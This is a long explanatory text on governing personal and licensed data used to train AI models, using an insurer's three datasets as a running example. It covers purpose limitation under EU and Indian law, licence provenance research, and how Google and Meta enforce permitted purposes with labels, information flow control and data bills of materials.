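India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 leaves less to judgement. An organisation needs either consent or one of the "legitimate uses" in section 7, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats separately from consent. The list covers state benefits and functions, legal duties and court orders, medical emergencies, epidemics, disasters, certain employment purposes, and data that a person volunteered for a specified purpose without objecting to its use. It has no general entry for a company's legitimate interests and no equivalent of the EU's five factors.

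An Indian insurer could argue that sorting a customer's letter, and perhaps training a model to sort letters, is part of the purpose for which the customer sent it. If that argument fails, the insurer has to ask its customers for consent, and some of the people who sent the 400,000 letters will have moved, died or stopped opening its emails.

A closed list is more predictable than a balancing test, but it isn't stricter in every respect. The Indian Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. A company that trains on public posts may therefore face fewer limits in India than in the EU, where the GDPR still protects such data.

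### Using a model that broke the rules in training

The legal question can also arise after training, when a company wants to use a model whose developer processed personal data unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The answer depends largely on whether the model still contains personal data. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant, so the developer's intention to make it anonymous is not enough.

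If the model does contain personal data and the developer uses the model, authorities decide case by case whether training and use are separate purposes, and how far the original breach affects the later use. If another company deploys the model, that company must make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. It should consider where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. How deep the assessment must go depends on the risks.

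If the developer has genuinely made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers the model's operation, and the earlier breach does not make later use unlawful. The developer is still responsible for the breach, and a regulator can fine it or, in some cases, order deletion. The GDPR still covers any new personal data that users enter into the model.

This gives a buyer a reason to ask about provenance even though it did not train the model. It also gives a careless developer an incentive to claim that its model is anonymous. Experiments have recovered whole books from language models, which suggests that this claim will often be hard to support for a model that produces free text. The claim is easier to defend for a small classifier that returns only a category, though an expert who can inspect the classifier's parameters may learn more than an ordinary user.

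### The licence and the source of the copy

The next step is to check contracts and licences. A licence may allow research but not commercial use, or copying but not changes. It may require anyone who shares a derived work to do so on the same terms (share-alike). A licence covers only the rights the licensor can grant. For instance, the publisher of dataset C can license its list of 2 million links, but not the linked pages.

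Bartz v. Anthropic shows why the source of a copy should be a separate question. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for training its Claude models on their books. In June 2025 a US federal judge called the training "exceedingly transformative" and found that it was fair use, which under US law permits some copying without the owner's consent. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of print books it had bought, but he did not extend fair use to pirated copies it had downloaded and kept in a central library. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026).

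The company's legal position could thus differ for two copies of the same novel used in the same training run, depending on whether it had bought or pirated each one. A team that had asked only whether training was lawful would have missed the expensive part, which was how the company acquired the copies. The case is a limited guide, because it settled before an appeal court could review the reasoning, and US courts have not agreed on fair use in other AI cases. Access also matters under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which allows text and data mining of works to which the user has lawful access, unless the rights holder has reserved that use.

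Some of the pirated books had reached developers through a dataset called Books3. Jewitt and colleagues report that it contained 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik. It circulated under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive, so anyone who read only the licence would have approved it.

### How reliable licence information is

Books3 was an extreme case, but wrong and missing licences are common. Much of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models, and GitHub, where programmers share code.

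*The Data Provenance Initiative (2023)* was an early attempt to measure the problem. Its researchers worked with lawyers to trace more than 1,800 text datasets (a figure from MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI*) to their original sources and licences. Hosting sites listed more than 70% of the licences for popular datasets as "unspecified", and the team reduced that share to 30% by searching for the missing terms. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences shown were in a different category of permitted use from the licence the original author had chosen, and many were more permissive than the author intended.

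A dataset's licence can be correct and still mislead if the dataset uses data from other datasets. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built a program to trace the sources of 3,612 datasets, mostly the most-downloaded ones on Hugging Face. The program found 17,429 datasets, models, websites and tools in all, but licence terms for only 8,072 of them. The longest chain of sources had 16 steps.

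The program scores each item on 18 legal criteria, such as whether its terms allow commercial use or modification. It then takes the worst score in the chain:

final score on a criterion = lowest score among the dataset and everything it draws on

Judged by their own terms, 2,852 datasets looked fit for commercial use. After the program traced their sources, only 605 (21%) still did. These figures measure risk under the researchers' rules, and no court has ruled on the other 2,247 datasets. Taking the lowest score is cautious, because one restrictive source counts in full even if it supplied only a few lines or was just a tool used to edit the text. But the drop shows how much someone can miss by reading only a dataset's own licence.

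Tracing sources by hand is also slow and inaccurate. Kim and colleagues gave 216 datasets to their program and to five trained lawyers, and compared both with an answer key that legal experts had agreed on. They divided the number of items in both the answer and the key by the number in either, so an answer with three of four true sources and one false one would score 3/5, or 60%. The program scored 81% for finding sources and 96% for licence terms, while the lawyers scored 64% and 88%. The program took 53 seconds and cost $0.29 per dataset, against about 40 minutes and $207 for a lawyer. The researchers had built and trained the program for this task, so its lead may shrink on unfamiliar material. Even so, an insurer should not assume that having one lawyer read one licence page is a complete check.

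Restrictions also disappear as data passes into models and models into products. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected details of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched for popular models in 136,375 code repositories. They checked whether the licence at each step was compatible with the one before it. The share of links in conflict depended heavily on whose compatibility rules they applied:

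| Link | The study's own rules | Rules from an earlier study | Rules from an EU licensing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

Most of the study's headline 35.5% conflict rate for models in applications comes from licences written specially for AI models, some of which forbid uses such as surveillance. Jewitt and colleagues read these licences as requiring developers to pass the original terms on, so they count a conflict when an application carries only a permissive licence. This pattern accounts for 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts, and without it the rate would be about 5%. The older rules miss real restrictions because they were not designed for AI licences, but the 35.5% figure depends on one reading of those licences, and a court might read some of them differently.

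A developer who chose the wrong licence for an application can often pick another. But if a developer trained a commercial model on data restricted to non-commercial use, changing the model's licence does not fix the conflict. The developer would have to start again with different data or get permission.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt et al.) traced 232,270 complete chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared licence. Among the chains with a licence at every stage, permissive terms reached the application 95.1% of the time, while terms in each stricter category did so less than 7% of the time. One popular language model has a permissive licence, although nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three require share-alike. The study covers popular projects that disclose their training data. Only 7.1% of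 models on Hugging Face do so, and nobody knows whether the rest are better or worse.

A permissive label may come without the licence text needed to give it effect. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found no full licence text in 96.5% of the 1,015 datasets and 95.8% of the 4,077 models it examined, all of which had permissive labels. A missing file is less serious than a false licence, and many of the people who released this work probably did mean to share it freely. But the text contains the conditions of use, and without it a company that has to prove its permission would have only a tag on a web page to show.

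### Models without a fixed purpose

All of this assumes someone can name the new purpose. The developer of a general language model can't list what people will do with it, and this difficulty has revived an older argument about whether purpose limitation suits modern computing. Some critics quoted by Biega and Finck wanted organisations to be free to reuse data for one purpose after another, and two of them wrote that the principle "will have to be abandoned".

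Biega and Finck disagree. They argue that nobody can judge a dataset's risks when it is collected, because companies can infer politics, personality or sexual preferences from ordinary behaviour. Limiting the dataset's later uses limits those risks. They also cite studies in which additional data brought diminishing gains, which undermines the claim that companies need all the data they can get.

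Their 2021 defence concerns search, recommendation and decision systems, and it applies only in part to general models. Diminishing returns are a reason to collect less data, but they don't help a developer state a purpose for the data it does collect. As a purpose, "answering users' questions" seems no more specific than "improving user experience".

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, proposes extending purpose limitation from data to models. They point to a gap in European law. Once an organisation has anonymised its training data, or produced a model that contains no personal data, someone else can reuse the result for a purpose the people in the data would never have accepted. Their examples include insurance risk scoring and screening job applicants. Under their proposal, anyone who trains a model would have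 to state its purpose, and nobody could use the model for anything else.

The rule would work well for the insurer, because the stated purpose would bar its pricing department from reusing the sorting model to estimate which customers were likely to claim again. It is harder to apply to a general model. If the developer must state a narrow purpose, it can't offer the model for general use, but if it may state a broad one, the rule restricts very little. Supporters could reasonably accept the loss of general use and say that models trained on everyone's data should not be available for everything, but this would prohibit many harmless uses along with the harmful ones.

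The French data protection authority, the CNIL, lets developers of general-purpose systems define their purpose by the type of system and the capabilities they can reasonably foresee, instead of listing every use. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office treats developing a model and building an application on it as separate purposes, so each needs its own justification. Developers often rely on legitimate interest as their legal ground, but this does not make a vague purpose more specific.

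The regulators' approach is more practical than requiring a complete list of uses in advance, because the company that builds an application knows its purpose. But it gives less protection to the people whose data went into the model, who may have no dealings with that company and no way to learn what it is doing. It also leaves open most of the gap that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe, because a truly anonymous model can be transferred without anyone having to compare its new use with the data's original purpose.

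### The decisions on datasets A and B

Dataset A raises little difficulty over contracts or copies, because customers sent the letters to the insurer themselves. The decision depends on whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The two are closely linked, because sorting a claim is part of handling it, and customers expect the insurer's staff to read their letters. A mistake by the model would usually cause only a short delay while someone forwards the letter.

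The main problem is what the letters contain. A letter about a car accident may describe injuries, and one about a burglary may accuse a neighbour. Article 9 of the GDPR places extra restrictions on health data, and an exception that lets the insurer use medical details to settle a claim does not clearly extend to training a model. The insurer should leave out letters that describe injuries or accuse someone of a crime, remove names and account numbers from the rest, and allow the model to return only a type of claim. It would then have a good case that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. It would still need a legal ground, probably legitimate interest, and would have to tell customers about the new purpose before training starts. Customers could then object.

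Dataset B fails on its licence. Calling the project "research" would not help, because the model is meant for the claims desk. A commercial licence from the seller would solve that problem, but the letters in B came from other companies' customers. The insurer would still have to find out what those companies told their customers, how the seller obtained the letters and whether it had the right to pass them on. If the seller can't document this, the insurer should leave B out, even if the seller offers a lower price.

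The insurer should write down each decision with the exact purpose, the versions of the notice and licence it relied on, any conditions, and the name of the person who decided. For A, it might write "training a model to sort claims by type, without injury or crime letters". If it wrote only "approved for AI", the pricing department could reasonably assume that the approval covered its model too.

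## Enforcing permitted purposes inside the training pipeline

The insurer has decided in writing that the data team may use dataset A, without the injury or crime letters, to train a model that sorts claims by type. But the written decision doesn't stop the training program from using the data in other ways. To enforce the decision, the insurer needs to attach labels to its data. Labels are machine-readable notes on what the data is and how people may use it. The insurer also needs a policy engine, software that reads the labels and allows or blocks each use.

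Much of the public detail on enforcing permitted purposes at scale comes from Google and Meta, each describing its own systems.

### A shared vocabulary

Novak and colleagues use location to show why everyone in an organisation has to label data in the same terms. A location can be where a user is standing, a place she is searching for or a shop she is reading about, and it can be as precise as a street address or as coarse as a postcode. If one engineer labels a nine-digit US postcode "ZIP+4" and another labels it "COARSE", a rule written for one label will miss data carrying the other. A very detailed vocabulary confuses the people who apply it, while a very coarse one stops different policies from sharing the same labels.

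The Data Use Ontology, published by health researchers, shows how this can work. It lists 25 standard terms for what researchers may do with data from patients and volunteers. It grew out of 19 "consent codes" proposed in 2016, whose meanings users could not vary or reverse, according to *Getting your DUCs in a row*. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) divides the newer terms into permissions, such as "general research use", and modifiers, which add limits or duties within a permission.

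The permissions form a hierarchy. Research on a specific disease falls under health research, which falls under general research. Software can therefore approve a cancer study on data labelled for general research, because the request is narrower than the permission. It can also refuse a general study on data labelled for cancer. A program that only checked whether the wording of the two labels matched would refuse both.

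By February 2021 organisations had applied these terms to more than 200,000 datasets, although about 99% of them came from a Japanese biobank network that counts every sample as a dataset. Lawson and colleagues report that the vocabulary matched about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets examined. But someone still has to decide what the original consent form meant before applying a standard term. Some committees, for example, have read a ban on "commercial use" as excluding companies, while others have read it as excluding commercial purposes, whoever pursues them.

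*Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) describes software that matches researchers' requests to these labels. In one comparison, the software agreed with a human committee on all 51 requests. That is encouraging, but 51 agreements are compatible with a true disagreement rate of nearly 6%, and committees sometimes disagree about what a consent form allows. The software currently advises committees, which make the decision. Committee members interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* unanimously rejected fully automated decisions.

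The insurer needs only four purposes: claims handling, fraud detection, pricing and research. Suppose its lawyers have cleared A for claims handling and fraud detection, while B remains research-only. The sorting model counts as claims handling. The claims-handling label is broader than the written decision on A, so the insurer also has to mark the injury and crime letters that the decision excludes.

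### Labels on datasets, rows and fields

A label can apply to a whole dataset, to one row (a single letter, in dataset A) or to one field within a row, such as an account number. Organisations can label at several levels at once if they keep the labels consistent.

| Level | What the insurer could do with A | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Approve or block all 400,000 letters with one check | One injury letter restricts the whole dataset |
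| Row | Leave out the injury and crime letters and keep the rest | Every letter needs its own label and check |
| Field | Hide account numbers but keep the text around them | Someone has to find and label the parts of each letter |

If 60,000 of the letters describe injuries or accuse someone of a crime, row labels would let the insurer train on the other 340,000, but it would have to create and store 400,000 labels.

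Novak and colleagues favour dataset labels for pre-training, where a few researchers work with a few very large datasets, and row labels for fine-tuning, where more researchers mix examples from different sources. This advice suits A, which the insurer will use for fine-tuning, but not C. The 2 million links in C lead to pages with many owners and many sets of terms, so a single label on the list would either block pages the insurer may use or admit pages it may not use.

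The labels also need access rules. Google generally favours letting all staff read all but the most detailed labels while restricting access to the data, so that a developer can find a useful dataset without opening it.

### People and programs that apply labels

Engineers at Google can label data when they write the code that defines it, while they still remember what each field is for. When they submit the code, a machine-learning program suggests labels, which the engineers accept or reject. People can explain why a file exists, which a program usually can't, but they make typing errors and are too slow to label everything.

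Automatic labelling has trouble with context. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a field called "age", which might hold a person's age or the time left before a computer discards a temporary file. Only the person's age needs protection. Similarly, a 64-bit integer could be a timestamp or a user's ID (Meta, 2025). By 2025, the company had descriptions of more than 100 million data structures across over 100 systems, so it could not rely on engineers to label everything by hand.

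Meta now gives its classifier other evidence besides the field name, including the code that uses the field, the team that owns it and the data's earlier sources. Fixed rules settle about 85% of requests in milliseconds. A language model handles the other 15% or so, but it takes seconds and uses roughly 400 times as much computing per request. At those rates the language model would account for nearly 99% of the computing, so Meta has good reason to turn the model's stable decisions into fixed rules. A person has to approve any new rule that could change how the company protects sensitive data.

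### Google's checks on a training job

When a program tries to read, write, send or transform data, Google's policy engine checks the action, the labels and the context against all relevant policies, which often contain hundreds of constraints or more.

Google first applies the engine when a team configures a training job. The team must declare everything the job will read and write, and the engine checks the whole plan before training starts. If the insurer's team listed B as an input to the claims model, the engine would block the job with almost no work wasted. The team could leave B off the list, by mistake or on purpose, but Google's systems automatically record what programs read and write, and these records can reveal an undeclared dataset.

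While the job runs, a filter checks each item and leaves out those whose labels do not permit the use. At the insurer, it would remove the injury and crime letters. It can also apply customers' recent decisions. For preferences that change, Novak and colleagues suggest storing the user's identifier and looking up her current choice, because a stored choice goes out of date. If a customer objects on Tuesday, a label written on Monday would still let her letter through. Looking up her current choice would keep the letter out from then on, but could not undo training steps that had already used it.

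Filtering during training can also waste an expensive run if too little data remains, so Google recommends estimating beforehand how much the filter will remove. According to Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*, Google removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens when it filtered out material that publishers had withheld from AI training. The figures come from an August 2024 Google document that US government lawyers produced at an antitrust trial in May 2025.

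The testimony also showed that a filter's effect depends on the policy behind it. Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, confirmed that the search division could still train on the withheld material for use in search, because the publishers' opt-out covered only DeepMind's work. The filter may have worked as designed, but a publisher who thought the opt-out covered all of Google's AI would still have been wrong, and better filtering software would not have helped.

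Google also reviews a dataset's lineage before training to see whether people have approved it or whether it has gone through the required changes. For A, a reviewer would confirm that the copy offered for training came from the step that removes customers' names. Lineage shows only what has already happened, so Google uses it to verify the other checks, not to replace them.

When any of these checks finds that a label is missing, a policy engine can "fail open" and allow the use, or "fail closed" and block it. Novak and colleagues recommend choosing separately for each kind of label. A missing file format might safely take a default value, but a missing label needed for legal compliance should stop the job. The insurer should fail closed when a purpose label is missing, because failing open would allow uses that nobody has confirmed are permitted. The pages behind C would therefore stay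 out of training until someone has labelled them.

### What happens when datasets are combined

Checking each dataset separately is not enough once an engineer combines them. If she merges datasets A and B into a new table, the policy engine must also determine which uses of that table are permitted.

Information flow control is an established method from computer security that answers this by tracking labels as data moves through a system. In its usual form, anything made from restricted data is at least as restricted as its sources. For purposes, this becomes an intersection rule. Let P(D) be the set of purposes permitted for dataset D. If an output O uses datasets D₁ to Dₙ, then

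P(O) ⊆ P(D₁) ∩ P(D₂) ∩ … ∩ P(Dₙ)

A purpose is permitted for the output only if it is permitted for every input. The symbol ⊆ means "contained in", so the organisation can add restrictions to the output but cannot remove any.

For the insurer's datasets:

- P(A) = {claims handling, fraud detection}
- P(B) = {research}
- P(A) ∩ P(B) = ∅, the empty set.

The insurer therefore may not use the combined data for any purpose. Even research is ruled out, because A is not cleared for it. If the seller of B agreed to add claims handling to the licence, and B passed the other checks, the intersection would become {claims handling}. The insurer could then train the sorting model on both datasets, but could not use that model to detect fraud, even though A permits that use.

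The order of training doesn't change a model's permitted purposes. The team cannot avoid B's restrictions by training on B, deleting it and then fine-tuning on A, because the final model has still used both. If a dataset has no label, a system that fails open treats it as permitting every purpose, so it adds no restriction, while a system that fails closed treats it as permitting none, so the intersection is empty and the model has no permitted purpose.

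*Flowsh* (2026) applies the method to AI agents and uses the same calculation for read permissions. If two files each have three permitted readers, and two people are on both lists, only those two may read anything derived from both files.

When the vocabulary of purposes is hierarchical, the software must expand each broad term into the narrower purposes it includes before computing the intersection. Otherwise, a literal comparison finds no overlap between "general research" and "cancer research", even though the first includes the second.

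### How Policy Zones checks a query

Meta built Policy Zones to enforce purpose limitation. Its labels, such as MESSAGING_DATA, mostly identify data that carries restrictions, and a separate configuration lists the purposes allowed for each label. Combining datasets combines their labels and narrows the permitted purposes. Because the rules are stored separately, Meta can change them without relabelling the data.

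Much of the processing in Meta's data warehouse uses SQL, a language for querying and combining tables. If the insurer had the same system, an engineer's query to merge letters from A and B would go through these steps:

1. A parser intercepts the query and works out which tables it reads, which table it writes and how it changes the data.
2. A policy service compares the labels on the inputs with the label on the output and the purpose of the work.
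3. If the flow is allowed, the service issues a cryptographically signed token that records the context of its decision.
4. The token travels with the query to a permission service, which checks it along with the engineer's own access rights before releasing any data.

Before Policy Zones, Meta's permission service checked a request to read one table separately from a request to write another, so it could not detect that data was moving from the first to the second. An analyst allowed to read B for research and to write to the claims project's folder would have passed both checks. With Policy Zones, the service can detect that one request feeds the other.

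Meta reports that the system controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day, from hundreds of thousands of distinct queries. It performs trillions of user-consent checks per hour, and a single flow may have to satisfy hundreds of policy requirements. These figures show that a large company can run such checks on everyday work, but they do not measure how many forbidden flows the system misses or how many harmless ones it blocks.

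### How a trained model inherits labels

In Meta's training systems, each workflow has a "model type" that states its business purpose. A workflow also takes on the label of the data it reads and passes that label to everything it writes, including temporary tables and the finished model. For example, a spam filter trained on messaging data such as delivery times, but not on the messages themselves, carries the MESSAGING_DATA label. Engineers can override an inferred label. If they can loosen restrictions this way as well as tighten them, overrides need careful review.

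According to Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025), a training job that uses data from a protected zone starts only if all its training data is permitted for the purpose. This applies the intersection rule to the whole job. Policy Zones checks the job's datasets and models rather than each row, which takes less computation, but the check is only as precise as the labels on those datasets.

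The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which controls access to large collections of human genomic data, also requires models to inherit restrictions from their training data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on controlled data, including its parameters, as a derivative of that data. Approved researchers may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and may not keep it after the project closes. NIH describes these limits as a temporary pause, adopted because such models may memorise and leak the data.

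Inheritance is not always legally required, since European data protection law may not cover a truly anonymous model. The insurer could try to argue that its sorting model is anonymous because it returns only a type of claim. But without the label, the pricing department could reuse the model without triggering a check, so the insurer should keep the label and make exceptions one at a time.

### Designs that Meta abandoned

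Before adopting information flow control, Meta relied on access lists for datasets and on "if" statements in code that checked whether a use was allowed. Access lists could enforce purposes only if engineers stored data for different purposes separately, and the checks in the code needed frequent audits as programs changed. Adding lineage helped the company find where data had gone, but people still had to audit many datasets one by one, and these checks did not run in real time.

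Meta's original policy language for Policy Zones could express intricate rules, so engineers rarely needed exceptions, but they struggled to understand why the system had blocked their work. The company replaced it with a flat list of readable labels and moved the difficult cases to a separate process for exceptions. Meta had also combined several requirements in a single set of annotations, and it separated them because the resulting conflicts were hard to resolve. The checks were too slow for the busiest systems until several rounds of redesign made them ten times more efficient.

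*Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, describes three early approaches that looked sound and were quick to build but later needed a redesign. Meta tried passing policies automatically between services across its systems, using one policy for every privacy requirement, and running all the checks for each data store at a single point. Many organisations would probably try something like the last approach first.

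Meta now advises solving one specific case from start to finish before building anything general. When it introduces a new rule, it can first run the check in a logging mode that records violations without blocking them. Engineers then resolve each violation by labelling the destination, blocking the flow or recording that the restricted data does not reach the destination. Meta starts enforcing the rule only after this work is done. This avoids breaking products people depend on, but forbidden flows can continue until then.

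A simpler system would be enough for the insurer, which has only three datasets. Meta accepts that separate storage is workable at a small scale. The insurer could keep B in a store that the claims model's training program has no permission to read, and automatically check the few jobs that combine data.

### Over-labelling and reclassification

The intersection rule can only remove permitted purposes. As data passes through more steps and mixes with more sources, its labels tend to become so restrictive that people can hardly use it, a problem known as label creep. If each of 20 datasets had an independent 90% chance of permitting a purpose, the chance that all 20 permit it would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real permissions are not independent, but adding a dataset still can't raise the chance that all of them permit the purpose.

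Language models make this worse because nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced a particular output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and concludes that, for now, an output has to carry the labels of all its inputs. After enough steps, everything carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. The paper considers one remedy, a graded label that estimates how much information came from each source. Graded labels would suit some confidentiality rules better than they would suit licences, because a ban on commercial use usually applies even if only 2% of the information in an output came from the licensed data.

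Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured label creep in simulated systems of AI agents. They varied how the agents were connected, how many there were and which tools they had. Network structure correlated strongly with the loss of usefulness (absolute rank correlation of up to 0.96). The simulations did not involve training pipelines, but they support the idea that an organisation can reduce creep by designing its systems to mix less data. The insurer, for example, could keep A and B in separate tables unless a job needs both.

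The other remedy is to remove a label when the data no longer needs it, which Meta calls reclassification. For example, if a query reads the letters in A but writes only monthly counts of claims received, the counts probably don't need the same restrictions as the letters. Meta sets the grounds for reclassification separately for each label. They may include a strong privacy technique such as differential privacy, a check by another privacy system, or a review by human experts.

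Reclassification weakens the guarantee that information flow control provides, because a wrong decision lifts the restrictions on the data and everything made from it. Anonymisation is a common reason to remove a label, but no label then limits what others do with the data, which is the gap that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe. The reason for removing a label also has to address the reason for the restriction. Removing every name from B, for instance, would not change its licence.

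Even so, the insurer would find it hard to manage without reclassification. If engineers cannot get a sensible exception, some will look for a way around the system. The insurer should keep exceptions narrow and record who approved each one and why.

### Wrong labels and copies outside the system

A policy engine enforces the labels it is given, including wrong ones. If a classifier marks an ordinary field as personal data, the engine may block work that nobody objects to. If the classifier misses an injury letter, the letter goes into training, and every later check may pass. Overall accuracy can hide this kind of error. If 1% of the fields are sensitive, a program that labels everything "not sensitive" is 99% accurate but misses every sensitive field.

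Meta therefore measures performance on rare categories separately and compares the classifier with labels that people have reviewed. It hides any existing privacy label from the language model, which might otherwise copy it. To find fragile decisions, it removes one piece of evidence at a time and sends a case for review if the result changes. In one system, a bug in how the software handled hidden information sent the language model cases that fixed rules should have settled. The team kept adding rules and noticed only that their coverage seemed to have stopped growing.

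A label can also be wrong because someone misunderstood the requirement behind it. USENIX's *PEPR '26 Conference Program* (2026) lists a talk by two Meta engineers on using language models to turn written privacy requirements into controls. They name misinterpreted requirements and gaps in lineage among the failures they encountered. The insurer could make the same mistake without using a language model if an engineer thought "claims handling" covered a model that predicts who will claim again.

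Labels cannot follow data everywhere it moves. Meta can parse SQL, but its engineers also write programs in general-purpose languages whose effect on the data is harder to trace. In these cases, Meta has fallen back on separate storage while it tries to extend Policy Zones. Some systems have no Policy Zones and still use the older checks. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025) lists keeping labels consistent across different systems among the main challenges.

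Copies outside the organisation's systems are worse, because no policy engine controls them. If an analyst downloads B to her laptop, or a contractor receives letters by email, the label may stay behind in the catalogue. Models can also lose their records when they are copied. Novak and colleagues note that if copying breaks a model's link to earlier processing, people have to transfer its documentation by hand. The insurer can reduce the risk by restricting downloads and running training jobs only on data from its own controlled storage. Someone could still retype a letter, but is unlikely to retype 50,000 of them.

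### Outside assessments

The closest thing to a public outside assessment of Meta's controls covers its privacy programme as a whole, not Policy Zones specifically. In April 2020 the FTC ordered Facebook, as the company was then called, to submit to regular independent assessments. The first review period was the six months from 25 October 2020 (Facebook, 2021). The assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, found that the key foundations were in place, "although their maturity and completeness vary", according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Protiviti's 230-page report also identified "substantial" shortfalls, but the public version withheld the details, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*.

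The FTC cited these findings in May 2023 when it proposed new restrictions, including a ban on making money from the data of users under 18 (Fortune, *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations*, 2023). In *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), Meta objected that the assessment covered only the first six months of a 20-year agreement, and denied violating the order. Meta (2024) later stated in a filing that it had addressed all of the 2021 findings and that a 2023 assessment had affirmed the programme's design. Nearly all of the supporting text is redacted in the public copy, so outsiders can't check either statement.

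The court testimony on publishers' opt-outs is useful because a Google executive gave it under oath, but it covers the scope of one policy, not the accuracy of the software.

The insurer could directly test how often forbidden data gets through. It could place 100 invented letters labelled "research only" among its files, then try to train a commercial test model on them by every route its staff normally use. If 12 letters reached the training program, the controls would have missed 12% of them, and the insurer could trace the routes those letters had taken.

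## What data inventories and bills of materials record

Labels depend on a data inventory, which lists the datasets an organisation holds, with their location, owner and sensitivity. The insurer's policy engine can check dataset B only in locations the insurer knows about. If an analyst copied the letters to another folder, the copy probably has no label. An engine that blocks unlabelled data would block the copy, but the data team still wouldn't know what the folder contains or that the seller's licence covers it.

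An inventory can be simple. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the US Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) point to the payment card industry's security standard. It requires companies to list their custom software and the third-party components in it, but prescribes little detail. They suggest extending this kind of rule to data and models. A spreadsheet with one row per dataset could be enough for the insurer, as long as each row names an owner who can explain why the dataset exists.

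### Finding datasets and sensitive data

Staff can begin with what the organisation already knows. Database administrators can export lists of tables, and the accounts department will have an invoice for B. Automatic discovery then looks for what people have forgotten, usually in these steps:

1. A program logs in to each storage system and lists the files and tables.
2. It opens all or part of each one.
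3. It searches for patterns, such as the 16 digits of a payment card, and tests the matches.
4. A trained classifier looks for sensitive text that has no fixed pattern.
5. A person reviews the results and assigns an owner.

Card numbers are fairly easy to find. Card issuers calculate the last digit from the others, so a simple test rejects nine in ten random 16-digit numbers. No such test exists for health data, which may contain no medical terms, as in "my neck hasn't been right since the crash".

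Recall is the share of sensitive items that the program flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are sensitive. Suppose again that 60,000 of the 400,000 letters in dataset A describe injuries or accuse someone of a crime. A program with 95% recall that also wrongly flags 5% of the other letters would flag 57,000 sensitive letters, miss 3,000 and wrongly flag 17,000. Its precision would be 57,000 / 74,000, or 77%. Without further checks, the 3,000 missed letters would go into training.

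The same error rates make the program's warnings much less reliable when the data is rare. If only 400 letters contained a card number, the program would find 380 of them but raise 19,980 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct, and reviewers would soon stop reading them carefully.

To estimate how much the program misses, someone has to read letters it did not flag. In the first example, a random sample of 300 unflagged letters would contain about three that the program should have caught. The insurer should do this itself instead of relying on a vendor's accuracy figure, because its customers may describe injuries differently from the people in the vendor's test files.

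Discovery programs that read only samples can miss more. If 400 of the 400,000 letters contain a card number, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Discovery programs also miss whatever they cannot read, such as encrypted archives, a contractor's mailbox or the analyst's laptop. The insurer should list the systems it has not scanned, so that nobody mistakes a gap in the inventory for an absence of data.

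### What a bill of materials adds

An inventory changes whenever someone adds, moves or deletes a dataset, whereas a data bill of materials belongs to one version of one model and stays fixed.

Suppose the insurer trains version 1 of its sorting model in March on the 340,000 permitted letters from A. Then 2,000 customers object in June, and the insurer deletes their letters. The inventory should now show 338,000 letters. The bill of materials for version 1 should still show 340,000, along with the hash of the March file, because the model learned from the deleted letters too. When the team retrains in July, it writes a new bill for version 2 and keeps the old one.

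The bill lists datasets rather than individual letters, so the insurer would also need an index of the letters in the March file to tell a customer whether version 1 used her letter.

### From software parts to datasets

Software developers borrowed the parts list from manufacturing because most programs contain components written by other people. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists these components, their versions and how they depend on one another. When researchers find a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs for products that contain that component.

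The US government published minimum elements for software bills of materials (SBOMs) in July 2021. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, issued by the US cyber security agency CISA and partners in other countries, replaced them on 29 July 2026. The additions include a hash and a licence for each component. These are two of the most useful fields for checking data, and the official minimum for ordinary software did not include them until 2026.

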